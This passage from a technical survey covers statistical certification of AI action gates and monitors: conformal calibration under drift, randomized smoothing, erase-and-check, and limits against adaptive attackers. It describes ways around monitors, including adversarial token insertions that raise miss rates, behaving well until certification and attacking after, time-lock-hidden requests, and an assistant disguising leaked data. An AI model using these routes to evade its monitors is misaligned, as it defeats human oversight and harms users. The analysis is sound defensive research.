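With *λ* at 0.5, the stake reaches 20 after 122 catches in a row, and each miss adds about 26 to the number of catches needed. With the largest possible bet, 1/0.95, it takes 59 catches, the same number as in the perfect-run calculation, but a single miss reduces the stake to zero permanently.

Statisticians call such guarantees anytime-valid. They don't require exchangeable examples, but under drift they may establish less than they seem to. The operator has rejected the hypothesis that the miss chance was at least 5% throughout, which means it was lower at some point, but not necessarily now. If the gate did well on the letting agency's emails, the stake could reach 20 the day before the hospital joins.

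An operator can also bet the other way and treat a high stake as a sign that the miss rate is too high. Opoku and Banahene use this kind of alarm to interrupt an agent's run. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it doesn't limit how much harm occurs before a true one.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses e-processes to decide which outputs a changing model may release. Its example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. At most 5% of the released answers may fail a verifier, a program that checks things like doses and guideline citations. The method runs a separate e-process for each of 15 thresholds. It releases answers using the most permissive threshold with enough evidence to support it, and releases nothing if no threshold has enough.

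With high probability, the share of released answers that fail never exceeds the sum of *α*, an allowance for drift, and a term that shrinks as more answers are released. The operator must supply the allowance for drift, so the method still needs an assumption about how fast the distribution changes.

In 480 test runs on eight benchmarks, the new method's failure rate never exceeded the limit. At the paper's main settings, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit at some point in every run at those settings, as one might expect from a method that controls only a long-run average.

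Khosravi and Huo also rearranged the test questions into 16 difficult orders to imitate sudden shifts. The new method again had no violations in 160 runs, compared with 135 for adaptive conformal inference. But the paper's table shows that it released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the abstract, which describes it as the only method that was both valid and released answers in every setting.

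The strongest assumption is the verifier, a deterministic program whose output is treated as the truth. The guarantee covers only the failures this program can detect. If it is fast enough to run before release, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails. The statistical method is useful when the result comes later or is impractical to obtain for every answer. No such program exists for the personal-data policy.

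### Detecting a change without labels

An operator can at least watch the monitor's scores, which requires no labels. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the shares of old and new scores that fall below any given value. The test raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 simulated streams with a sudden change. In the other 13.2%, the alarm came before the change, or a matching stream without any change also raised one. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came about 40 inputs after the change on average, so a gate would have decided on those actions with an outdated threshold.

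The changes were easy to detect because each stream switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Ordinary variety also raised one monitor's false-alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4%, when Leong tested it on harmless prompts from several sources, such as code and creative writing. In a simulation where only some inputs changed, the test detected the shift 80% of the time only if at least 20% of inputs changed. Another test, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% change after about 930 inputs.

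A change that matters to a gate may barely move the overall distribution of scores. If 1% of actions are dangerous and every one of them changes, the distribution moves by at most one percentage point, but the miss rate could go from 1% to 100%. A change in safe actions, on the other hand, could set off an alarm without affecting the miss rate.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often certified thresholds fail after a shift. The models it tested choose from a list of options and may decline to answer. It used *Learn then Test* to set thresholds that should keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with 90% confidence. On shifted data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. If the guarantee had still applied, the expected number would have been at most 2.7.

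The quality of the score mattered here too. When Saeed and colleagues used the model's highest probability as the score, the same certification failed in 5 to 15 of the 27 tests. Their system chose its threshold according to how far the inputs had drifted and became stricter after an alarm, but these adjustments made little difference.

After an alarm, the operator can have people approve actions until there are enough new dangerous examples to certify the gate again. A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 such examples. If 1% of actions are dangerous, people would have to review about 5,900 actions to find them. If people reviewed only a random 5% of actions, the agent would have to take about 118,000, and its work might well have changed again by then.

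## Can a gate be certified against every attack of a limited size?

An operator can certify a gate against every attack in a precisely defined set, such as all attacks that append at most 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) to a text. To build this kind of robustness certificate, the operator states which alterations an attacker may make and then proves that none of them changes the gate's verdict.

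Testing every alteration is impossible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ ways to add 20 tokens, so the proof has to cover every alteration at once.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

The best-known certificate comes from image recognition. Suppose the monitor checks pictures that the assistant wants to send. With randomized smoothing, the gate makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the monitor on them all and uses the majority verdict. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

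Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large an alteration the majority can withstand. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that the monitor blocks a noisy copy. If *p* is above one half, the majority verdict remains "block" for every alteration smaller than

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 99%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and *R* is 1.16. An alteration of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

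The proof is based on the monitor that an attacker could fool most easily among all those that block a share *p* of the noisy copies. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that this monitor separates "block" from "allow" by a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. An alteration of size *r* lowers this monitor's share of "block" votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*. Every other monitor with the same *p* does at least as well, so the certificate requires no assumption about how the monitor works.

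More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifier with *σ* at 0.25 classified 67% of photos correctly, and 49% were both classified correctly and certified against alterations up to size 0.5. For alterations up to size 3, the best choice of *σ* was 1, which reduced the share classified correctly to 44% and the share also certified to 12%.

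### Why the certificate can be wrong

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a Clopper–Pearson lower bound in the formula. If 99,000 copies get the same verdict, the bound is about 98.9%, and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to 1.15. They allowed a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large, so the certificate covers every alteration within that radius with 99.9% confidence.

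Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because the bound on *p* then comes from the perfect-run calculation:

| Noisy copies, all with the same verdict | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50*σ* |
| 1,000 | 2.46*σ* |
| 100,000 | 3.81*σ* |

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls computing time the main weakness of randomized smoothing. In the 2019 tests, certifying one ImageNet photo took 110 seconds. Using fewer samples takes less time, but it raises either the chance of certifying a verdict that an attacker can change or that of failing to certify one that is safe from attack.

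A gate runs much faster if it takes a vote without calculating a radius. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photos because the vote was too close. A gate would have to block in those cases, so an attacker could stop legitimate work by altering a safe picture just enough to make the vote too close.

### From pixels to words

There is no obvious way to add a little random noise to a word, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) shows a model random selections of a text's tokens and takes a vote. The method uses a Clopper–Pearson bound and abstains when the vote is too close.

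Counting the selections that an attack can affect gives the margin such a vote needs. Suppose a text has 50 tokens, each vote is based on 10 of them chosen at random, and an attacker may replace any 3. A selection avoids all three replaced tokens with probability (40 × 39 × 38)/(50 × 49 × 48), or 50.4%. The attacker can change up to 49.6% of the votes, so a "block" verdict is guaranteed to keep its majority only if it started with more than 99.6% of them.

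If the monitor sees only 5 tokens at a time, the attacker can change at most 27.6% of the votes, so 77.6% of the votes is enough for certification. But the monitor then has to detect a leak from 5 tokens out of 50. In an email about a tenant's dialysis, most selections would leave out the word "dialysis".

### Erasing tokens and checking again

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a text method that doesn't need a majority. To protect against up to *d* tokens added at the end, the gate runs the monitor on the whole text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to *d*. It blocks the text if the monitor flags any of these versions.

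Suppose the monitor flags an email, and an attacker adds seven tokens to the end of it. One of the versions the gate checks has exactly those seven tokens erased. This version is the original email, so the monitor flags it and the gate blocks the altered email, whatever the seven tokens are.

The share of dangerous texts that the monitor flags without any attack is therefore also a certified detection rate under attack, so Kumar and colleagues could measure it without running attacks. Using Llama 2 as the monitor, they certified detection of 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small model trained for the task, flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test. By the perfect-run calculation, this result supports a miss rate of at most 2.5% on similar prompts, at 95% confidence. Without erasing, DistilBERT missed every harmful prompt when the researchers added 20 tokens chosen to mislead it.

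The certificate prevents an attacker from turning "block" into "allow", but not the reverse. Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to make their own safe requests look harmful. But an agent also reads text from other people, and one of them might want the gate to block the agent's legitimate emails.

### The cost of checking every version

The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. This table allows up to three added tokens, and the lengths include them.

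| Where the attacker may add up to 3 tokens | Versions of a 50-token text | Versions of a 500-token text |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 148 | 1,498 |
| Anywhere, separately | 20,876 | 20,833,751 |

Each version of a safe text that the monitor checks adds another chance of a false block. If the monitor had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, it would block 0.4% of safe 50-token texts in the first row, 14% in the second and nearly all in the third. In practice the versions overlap so much that the monitor's mistakes are far from independent, so the false-block rate is lower.

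Kumar and colleagues kept the share of safe prompts blocked very low by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. With up to six tokens erased anywhere, the gate still allowed 119 of 120 safe prompts (99.2%). But it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even though the prompts were only about 14 tokens long.

The test was also easy, because the safe prompts asked about subjects such as Marie Curie's life and the harmful ones openly asked for help with crimes. Emails are harder because erasing a word can make a safe text look dangerous. If an email contains "a made-up card number" followed by 16 digits, one of the erased versions will lack "made-up", and the monitor may reasonably flag it.

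### Certificates that assume an attack is fragile

Another defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt. Its original certificate assumed that the attack is a string at the end of the prompt, and that it always fails once at least *k* of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by allowing the attack to succeed with probability up to *ε* after that many changes.

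Suppose a 200-character prompt ends in a 100-character attack, and the defence changes 20 characters at random in each copy. The chance that at least 5 of the changes land in the attack is 99.6%. If 5 or more changes to the attack make it fail at least 95% of the time (*k* = 5, *ε* = 5%), it fails on at least 0.95 × 99.6%, or 94.6%, of the copies.

The guarantee is limited by its dependence on *k* and *ε*, which are properties of the attack. Researchers can measure them for known attacks, but a new attack may be less fragile. Erase-and-check's certificate is stronger in this respect because it assumes limits only on the number and position of the added tokens. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guarantee for a related defence that disrupts the input and then repairs it.

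*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, points out that both certificates hold only under an assumption about where the harmful content is. If an attack doesn't fit that assumption, the certificate doesn't apply, and the defence is only as good as the model behind it. Operators can test the assumption by making increasingly large random changes and checking whether the attack gets weaker.

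### Combining a certificate with conformal calibration

Robust conformal prediction combines a certificate with conformal calibration, so the bound on the miss rate holds even if an attacker alters every dangerous action by up to the stated limit.

Erase-and-check is simple to combine with a calibrated threshold. The operator calibrates the threshold on the monitor's ordinary scores for unaltered leaks. In use, the gate gives each text the highest score of any of its versions. One version of an altered leak is the original, so the gate can miss the altered leak only if the original also scored below the threshold. A 5% limit on misses therefore still holds under attack, provided the original leaks are exchangeable with the calibration leaks. The drawback is that the gate makes more false blocks.

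The first method for images was RSCP, which Gendler and colleagues published in 2021. It averages the monitor's scores over noisy copies of the image. An alteration of size *r* can move this average by at most *r*/*σ* on the Φ⁻¹ scale, so the operator lowers the threshold by that amount. If the threshold is 0.60 and *r*/*σ* is 0.5, the new threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) − 0.5), or 0.40. Any dangerous image that averaged at least 0.60 before the attack will still average at least 0.40 afterwards.

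*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) found a flaw in RSCP's guarantee. The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but the software can only average a finite number of samples. RSCP did not account for the difference, so its guarantee was invalid in practice.

Their correction, RSCP+, uses the sample average itself as the score and applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the original input and once to the altered one. With *N* samples, each use allows for an error of

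*b* = √(ln(1/*β*)/(2*N*)),

which the sampling error exceeds with probability at most *β*. The operator also subtracts 2*β* from the target miss rate. With *β* at 0.1%, the threshold in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.29 if the gate uses 1,000 samples, and to 0.05 if it uses 100. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 may block nearly everything.

In the image tests, RSCP+ without further changes also returned every possible label for every image, the equivalent of block-all. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) also notes that RSCP+ often produces such trivial sets. Yan and colleagues made the sets smaller by adjusting the scores and the training. Their largest reduction on ImageNet was 16.9-fold, which still leaves about 59 labels per photo.

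### One noisy copy instead of thousands

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, avoid the estimate. They add noise once to each calibration example and once to each new input, and otherwise calibrate as usual. They certify the probability that the whole procedure succeeds, rather than each score. If the gate catches an unaltered dangerous input with probability *c* after noise is added, it catches an altered one with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*c*) − *r*/*σ*).

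To limit misses to 5% under attack, the operator has to aim for a lower miss rate on unaltered inputs, which takes more dangerous examples:

| Size of alteration relative to the noise (*r*/*σ*) | Target without an attack | Minimum dangerous examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 1 | 0.41% | 244 |
| 2 | 0.013% | about 7,500 |

On ImageNet, processing 1,000 photos took 33 seconds with one noisy copy of each and 71 minutes with 128 copies of each. Zargarbashi and colleagues also extended conformal risk control in this way and tested it on street scenes, where the software had to mask pedestrians and miss no more than 15% of their pixels on average. Pedestrians took up 1.6% of the image. The software masked 18.9% of the image without protection against small alterations and 25.2% with it.

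The guarantee holds on average over the noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed, so a gate needs fresh noise for each new input. But if it also draws fresh noise for an exact repeat, an agent that keeps proposing the same action gets another chance to pass each time. The gate could avoid this by storing its verdict and reusing it for repeats.

### A safety margin for a whole episode

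Ray extends the split-budget guarantee for whole episodes to cover an attacker who knows the monitor and its threshold. The attacker can change the monitor's input, up to a stated limit, but can't change the action or whether it is dangerous. For example, the limit might be 16 tokens inserted into a tool's output.

Let *η* be the most that any permitted alteration can raise the miss rate, at any threshold. If the operator has calibrated the gate to a miss rate of *δ*/*H* for episodes of up to *H* actions, Ray proves that

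chance of at least one miss in an episode ≤ *δ* + *Hη*.

The proof adds *η* to the miss rate at each step and then applies the union bound. With a 5% budget, 20 actions and an *η* of 0.1%, the limit rises from 5% to 7%.

The operator can restore the 5% limit by calibrating to *δ*/*H* − *η* instead. Here, that lowers the target from 0.25% to 0.15% and raises the minimum number of dangerous examples from 399 to 666. This works only if the operator has proved that *η* is below *δ*/*H*. If *η* is 0.25% or more, the target is zero or negative, and the gate has to block everything.

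Measured increases in the miss rate have been far larger than that. Ray chose one 16-token insertion in advance and added it to all 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. For 8 of 11 monitors, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The changes for the other three were too small to distinguish from chance. Here are five of the monitors:

| Monitor | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
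|---|---|---|
| Nova-Pro | 11% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 29% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 14% |

For seven of the eight affected monitors, even the low end of the uncertainty interval was an increase of at least 16 points. Ray's repair needs a margin that holds at every threshold, so it can't give these monitors a 5% limit against 16-token insertions, even for a single action. A margin covering only lower thresholds might be smaller, and a test at one threshold can't rule that out.

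There is some evidence that calibrated thresholds fail too. On Ray's separate set of 60 tool calls, a Qwen2.5-3B monitor calibrated to a 10% limit missed 3.7% of unaltered dangerous actions. It missed 88.9% with the most effective alteration Ray tried.

A test of this kind can show that *η* is large but not that it is small, because another insertion might work better. Proving an upper limit on *η* requires a method like erase-and-check. For a 200-token record with up to 16 added tokens, the gate must check 17 versions if the added tokens can only be at the end, 3,081 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 10²³ if they can be scattered.

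### Hiding what the attacker can change

An operator can make *η* zero by giving the monitor only information that the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested this on language models that classify network traffic. Attackers control some features of their own traffic, such as how many bytes they send.

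Li first calibrated on traffic with random alterations of the kind expected from an attacker, which restored the conformal guarantee for that kind of alteration. But an attacker who could repeatedly query the model's scores still reduced coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contained the true label, by up to 19 percentage points.

Li then removed every feature that the attacker could change, along with every feature computed from those. The attack could no longer affect the scores, so the coverage guarantee held exactly, however large the alterations were. In 180 attack attempts across three language models, the monitor's input never changed. Removing the features lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points. When Li removed only the features that the attacker controlled directly, a coverage gap of 0.5 to 1.0 points remained.

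This is the strongest guarantee among the recent results, but it is hard to apply to the email gate. The operator can hide web pages and tool results from the monitor, as Anthropic does with auto mode. But the monitor has to read the email to check it for personal data, and the assistant may have drafted the email from those pages, so the attacker can influence its wording too.

### Small edits and changes of meaning

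All the text certificates above measure an attack by the number of tokens or characters it changes, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "The tenant upstairs has started dialysis" and "the woman above us now goes to hospital three times a week to have her blood cleaned" disclose much the same thing in almost entirely different words. If a monitor flags the first sentence, a certificate for up to three changed tokens doesn't guarantee that it will flag the second.

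Raising the limit until it covers such paraphrases would force the gate to block some safe emails. For example, replacing a few digits of a real card number with asterisks makes an email safe, but a gate certified to keep blocking the original after any change of that size must block the redacted version too. Erase-and-check avoids this conflict because its certificate covers only additions, but that means it can't cover an attacker who rewords the original. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the original prompt for future work.

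Some earlier certificates cover word substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms. Such a list reflects meaning better than a token count does, but the certificates don't cover synonyms missing from the list, or paraphrases that reorder sentences or leave the key fact for the reader to infer.

A leak can also be of a new kind, rather than an altered version of an old one. Suppose the calibration set contains customers' addresses and card numbers, and the assistant then starts handling medical appointments. An appointment time at a cancer clinic may reveal a diagnosis. If the monitor doesn't recognise this as personal data, a certificate against added tokens can't help, because erasing tokens only recovers an email the monitor would have allowed.

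The assistant may also be able to disclose the same data without sending an email. It could share a link to the customer spreadsheet or copy the names into a calendar invitation, and a certificate for the email monitor doesn't cover either action. The operator would need to send those actions through a gate as well, and collect examples of the leaks each tool makes possible.

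## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who adapts to the gate?

Calibration can't limit the miss rate against an attacker who picks each action after the operator has fixed the threshold. The operator can still limit the total harm such an attacker does by withdrawing the agent's permissions when harm appears and by restricting what any allowed action can do. Both measures reduce how much work the agent completes.

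### Why old examples stop representing new ones

The earlier gate has a 1% miss rate and misses only the Welsh leaks. An attacker who discovers this weakness can translate every leak into Welsh, and the gate will miss them all.

The new leaks are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, because the attacker chooses them for their low scores. The likelihood-ratio limit for shifting distributions still holds, but Welsh leaks have become 100 times as common among leaks, so the limit on the miss rate is 100 × 1%, or 100%, which rules nothing out.

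An attacker may need little information to find questions where coverage is easy to lower. In tests by Hu and Su, attackers who didn't know the right answers chose 10% of the questions to target with their fabricated conversations. One attacker queried the system first and picked the questions on which it was least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but coverage over all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so an operator watching the average might not have noticed. Another attacker never queried the system and used a different model to guess which questions were hard. Coverage on the targeted questions fell by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 14.3 when the questions were picked at random.

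Many published defences have failed under adaptive testing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of twelve defences, most of which were defeated by attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Some recent results are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that planted instructions never succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the perfect-run calculation, that supports an upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate, but only for attackers and scenarios like those in the test. Willison made the same point about a trial in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and advised against production systems where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

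### What a calibration set full of attacks certifies

An operator could add known attacks to the calibration set, but the guarantee would then cover only that mixture of attacks. If the set contains 20 kinds of attack in equal numbers, a gate can meet a 5% limit on missed attacks while missing every example of one kind, and an attacker who uses only that kind gets through every time.

Separate thresholds for each kind, like those for each language, wouldn't cover a kind nobody has collected. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) deals with people who alter their data in response to a model, and its guarantee similarly holds only if the alterations the operator has modelled come close to covering the real ones.

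Training on known attacks has the same weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small agent and recorded the most successful attack on each. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that adapted to earlier results. The paper attributes part of the gap to training examples that covered too few strategies.

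The operator could also keep recalibrating as attackers change their behaviour, but this works only if the attackers' response to each new threshold is limited. *Performative Risk Control* adds a safety margin proportional to the change in threshold. The operator has to set the margin higher than the true strength of the attackers' response, which is usually unknown.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) works out when such a process can succeed, meaning when coverage can be guaranteed at the point where a model and the people reacting to it stop changing in response to each other. The answer depends on *L*, the most that the data distribution can move, in total variation distance, for each unit of change in the model. If *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment without sometimes returning every possible label,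 the equivalent of block-all. If *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)², so an *L* of 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as an *L* of 0, and an *L* of 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

An attacker who can always reword a leak to score just below the threshold makes *L* very large. Suppose the threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.59, and the attacker replaces emails that score 0.595 with ones that score 0.585. The old and new emails have no texts in common, so the distance between their distributions is 1. The threshold moved by 0.01, so *L* is at least 100.

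### An opponent who waits for the certificate

An attacker can also behave normally while the operator tests the system and attack once testing ends. Some car makers similarly built engines that met emission limits only under test conditions. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm an attacker can do this way.

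In Singh's model, an evaluator watches a system carry out tasks one at a time, records whether each ends in harm, and issues a certificate once the evidence is strong enough. The result needs four assumptions:

- The opponent sees the certificate before the next task.
- The certificate is final, and nobody acts on later outcomes.
- Until then, everything the evaluator observes follows the same probabilities as it would without an opponent.
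- The opponent can still interfere afterwards.

Let *n* be the total number of tasks, *S*₀ the task at which an unattacked system would earn its certificate, and *v* the chance that a task ends in harm once the opponent is active. By waiting, the opponent achieves

expected harmful tasks after certification = *v* × E[max(*n* − *S*₀, 0)].

Suppose the evaluator certifies a system after 59 harmless tasks in a row, and the system never causes harm unless attacked. If the opponent waits until certification and then causes harm in half of the remaining tasks, the expected number of harmful tasks out of 1,000 is 0.5 × 941, or about 470.

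The proof compares a system whose opponent waits until certification to act with a system that has no opponent. The evaluator sees the same thing in both before certification, so it issues the certificate at the same time. After that, every task in the system with the opponent ends in harm with probability *v*. The argument holds for any test, including one that the evaluator changes along the way or that uses secret random choices.

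A stricter test delays the certificate. If the evaluator in the example required 299 harmless tasks, only 701 of the 1,000 would remain, and the expected harm would fall to about 350 tasks. But a certificate usually permits a certain amount of future work. If it permits 1,000 further tasks, the expected number of harmful ones is 500 with either test. In general, let *H* be the number of further tasks, *p* the harm rate of an unattacked system, and 1 − *γ* the least probability with which the test certifies such a system. The expected excess is then at least

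*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*).

This expression doesn't include the strictness of the test. A test can lower the bound only by refusing certificates to more systems that nobody is attacking. Stricter tests also need more trials. In one of Singh's settings, with a reference harm rate of 45%, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 22,942 trials, compared with a budget of 40.

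The certificate can still be statistically valid, because it describes the system's behaviour during the test. Calibrating a gate once and then leaving it alone likewise describes only its behaviour during calibration. If nobody was attacking the assistant in January, the January data contain no information about what an attacker will do in June.

Singh tested the strategy on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the agent. All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. After each one, the agent attempted the same four tasks twice, once with the opponent active and once with it inactive. There were 96 violations in 192 tasks with the opponent active and none in 191 with it inactive, plus one inactive task that timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the active runs averaged 1.98 more violations per four tasks than the inactive runs (95% interval 1.67 to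 2.29).

Hiding the certificate may not help much. In another experiment, a language model played the opponent and received only a noisy hint before each task about whether assessment was still under way. The model's average estimate of the chance that assessment had ended was 7% during assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for an opponent that received random hints. The size of this increase is uncertain because some runs have missing outcomes. If all of those runs are counted against the finding, the increase is smaller and could be due to chance.

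### Monitoring that can withdraw permission

Singh's lower bound no longer applies if someone keeps recording outcomes and can revoke the system's permission to act. Singh proposes a monitoring rule closely related to the e-processes used for drifting data. After each task, the rule compares how well the record fits a reference harm rate *p*₀ with how well it fits a range of higher rates. If the higher rates fit better by a factor of 1/*δ* on average, the system stops permanently.

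If nobody is attacking and the harm rate never exceeds *p*₀, the chance of a false alarm is at most *δ*. For a deployment of *H* tasks, where *H* is at least 8, the rule also guarantees that

harmful tasks − *p*₀ × tasks run ≤ √(½*H*(ln(*H*/*δ*) + *ε*)) + 1,

where *ε* = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀). This second limit involves no probability. It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, because a larger excess would already have set off the alarm, so it covers an attacker who knows the rule and can see how close the alarm is. With *p*₀ and *δ* both at 5%, it gives:

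| Planned tasks | Largest possible excess with revocation | Expected excess without it, if half of tasks end in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.9 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 86.6 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 292.2 | 4,500 |

The excess with revocation grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so the attacker's gain per task shrinks as the deployment gets longer. The protection is modest in a short deployment.

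A monitor designed to detect only one high rate of harm can miss an attacker who causes harm steadily at a lower rate. In a robot simulation with a reference rate of 22.5%, Singh calculated that the best possible attack over 100 tasks would cause 35.22 excess harmful tasks against a monitor tuned to a rate of 88%, and 13.73 against the monitor that averages over many rates.

In live tests on agents, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Each deployment offered 24 tasks. The monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81 and revoked permission in 45 of the 48 deployments under attack. It raised no alarms in the 48 deployments without an attack.

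Part of this improvement came from running fewer tasks, with the average falling from 24.00 to 12.21. If half of those tasks had still ended in violations, there would have been about 6.1 violations. The actual number was lower, presumably because the attacker held back to avoid the alarm. Revocation also creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker who only wants to stop the assistant can set off the alarm on purpose.

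The harder problem for an email gate is that the monitor needs the true outcome of each task. As with adaptive conformal inference, the operator may never learn of a missed leak. If reports arrived 50 tasks late, an attacker could also cause harm in up to 50 more tasks. Revocation therefore works best for harms that show up quickly, such as a payment the user disputes the same day.

### Limits from cryptography

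Everything so far leaves open whether a much better monitor could catch every attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that check prompts before passing them to a language model. It proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

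The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The original design relies on the unproved assumption that there is no shortcut for repeatedly squaring a number modulo a product of two large primes without knowing the primes. The attacker hides the harmful request inside such a puzzle, which the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't.

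The theorem shows that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses once considered artificial have led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Their argument is a good reason to distrust claims that filters are secure for every possible model, but it isn't evidence that any particular assistant has this weakness.

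The theorem may also not apply to a gate because a gate doesn't have to be weaker than the agent. An operator can use the same model for both, though this makes decisions slower. Ball and colleagues also have results for much more powerful filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

The gate's position also matters, because a gate checks the action the model proposes, while a prompt filter has to predict that action from the prompt. If the assistant solves a hidden puzzle and then proposes an email with a customer's card number in plain text, the gate can read the number.

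Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that check outputs, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies to outputs whose harm is hidden, and they note that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. This result is more worrying for the email gate, because an assistant that cooperated with an attacker might disguise the card number in an email that looks harmless, and a gate that checked only the text might have no practical way to find it. A rule that allowed emails only to approved recipients would still keep the number from an attacker who wasn't on the list.

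### Limits from undecidability

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers filters with unlimited computing time. A perfect filter blocks every output that violates a policy and allows every other output. The paper proves that if a language model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in a finite number of steps whether an output violates it.

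The policy "Never write a program that would delete the database" is undecidable. A program might delete the database only after some other computation finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every computation whether it will finish. Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare, and Amer and colleagues show that their theorem puts no lower bound on the average error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of outputs accounts for all but a tiny share of the probability, say one in a million. A filter could store a list of the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. It would never allow a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than one time in a million. Undecidability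 alone therefore doesn't force a high error rate, although nobody could compile such a list for emails.

The theorem also doesn't apply to outputs with a maximum length. There are only finitely many of those, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although it may be impractical to find or run. The difficulty with the personal-data policy seems instead to be that people don't agree on exactly which sentences disclose personal data, so the operator has no precise policy for an algorithm to apply.

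An attacker makes the average error rate a poor guide whether or not the policy is decidable. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × their chance of success × smallest loss from a success.

If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes a loss of at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. That figure stays the same even if the gate is right 99.99% of the time on ordinary email.

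Amer and colleagues also point out that a monitor can enforce a policy perfectly if the policy forbids specific actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. For example, no algorithm can always predict from a program's text whether the program will delete the database, but a gate on the delete command can block that command when the program issues it.

### What an operator can still limit

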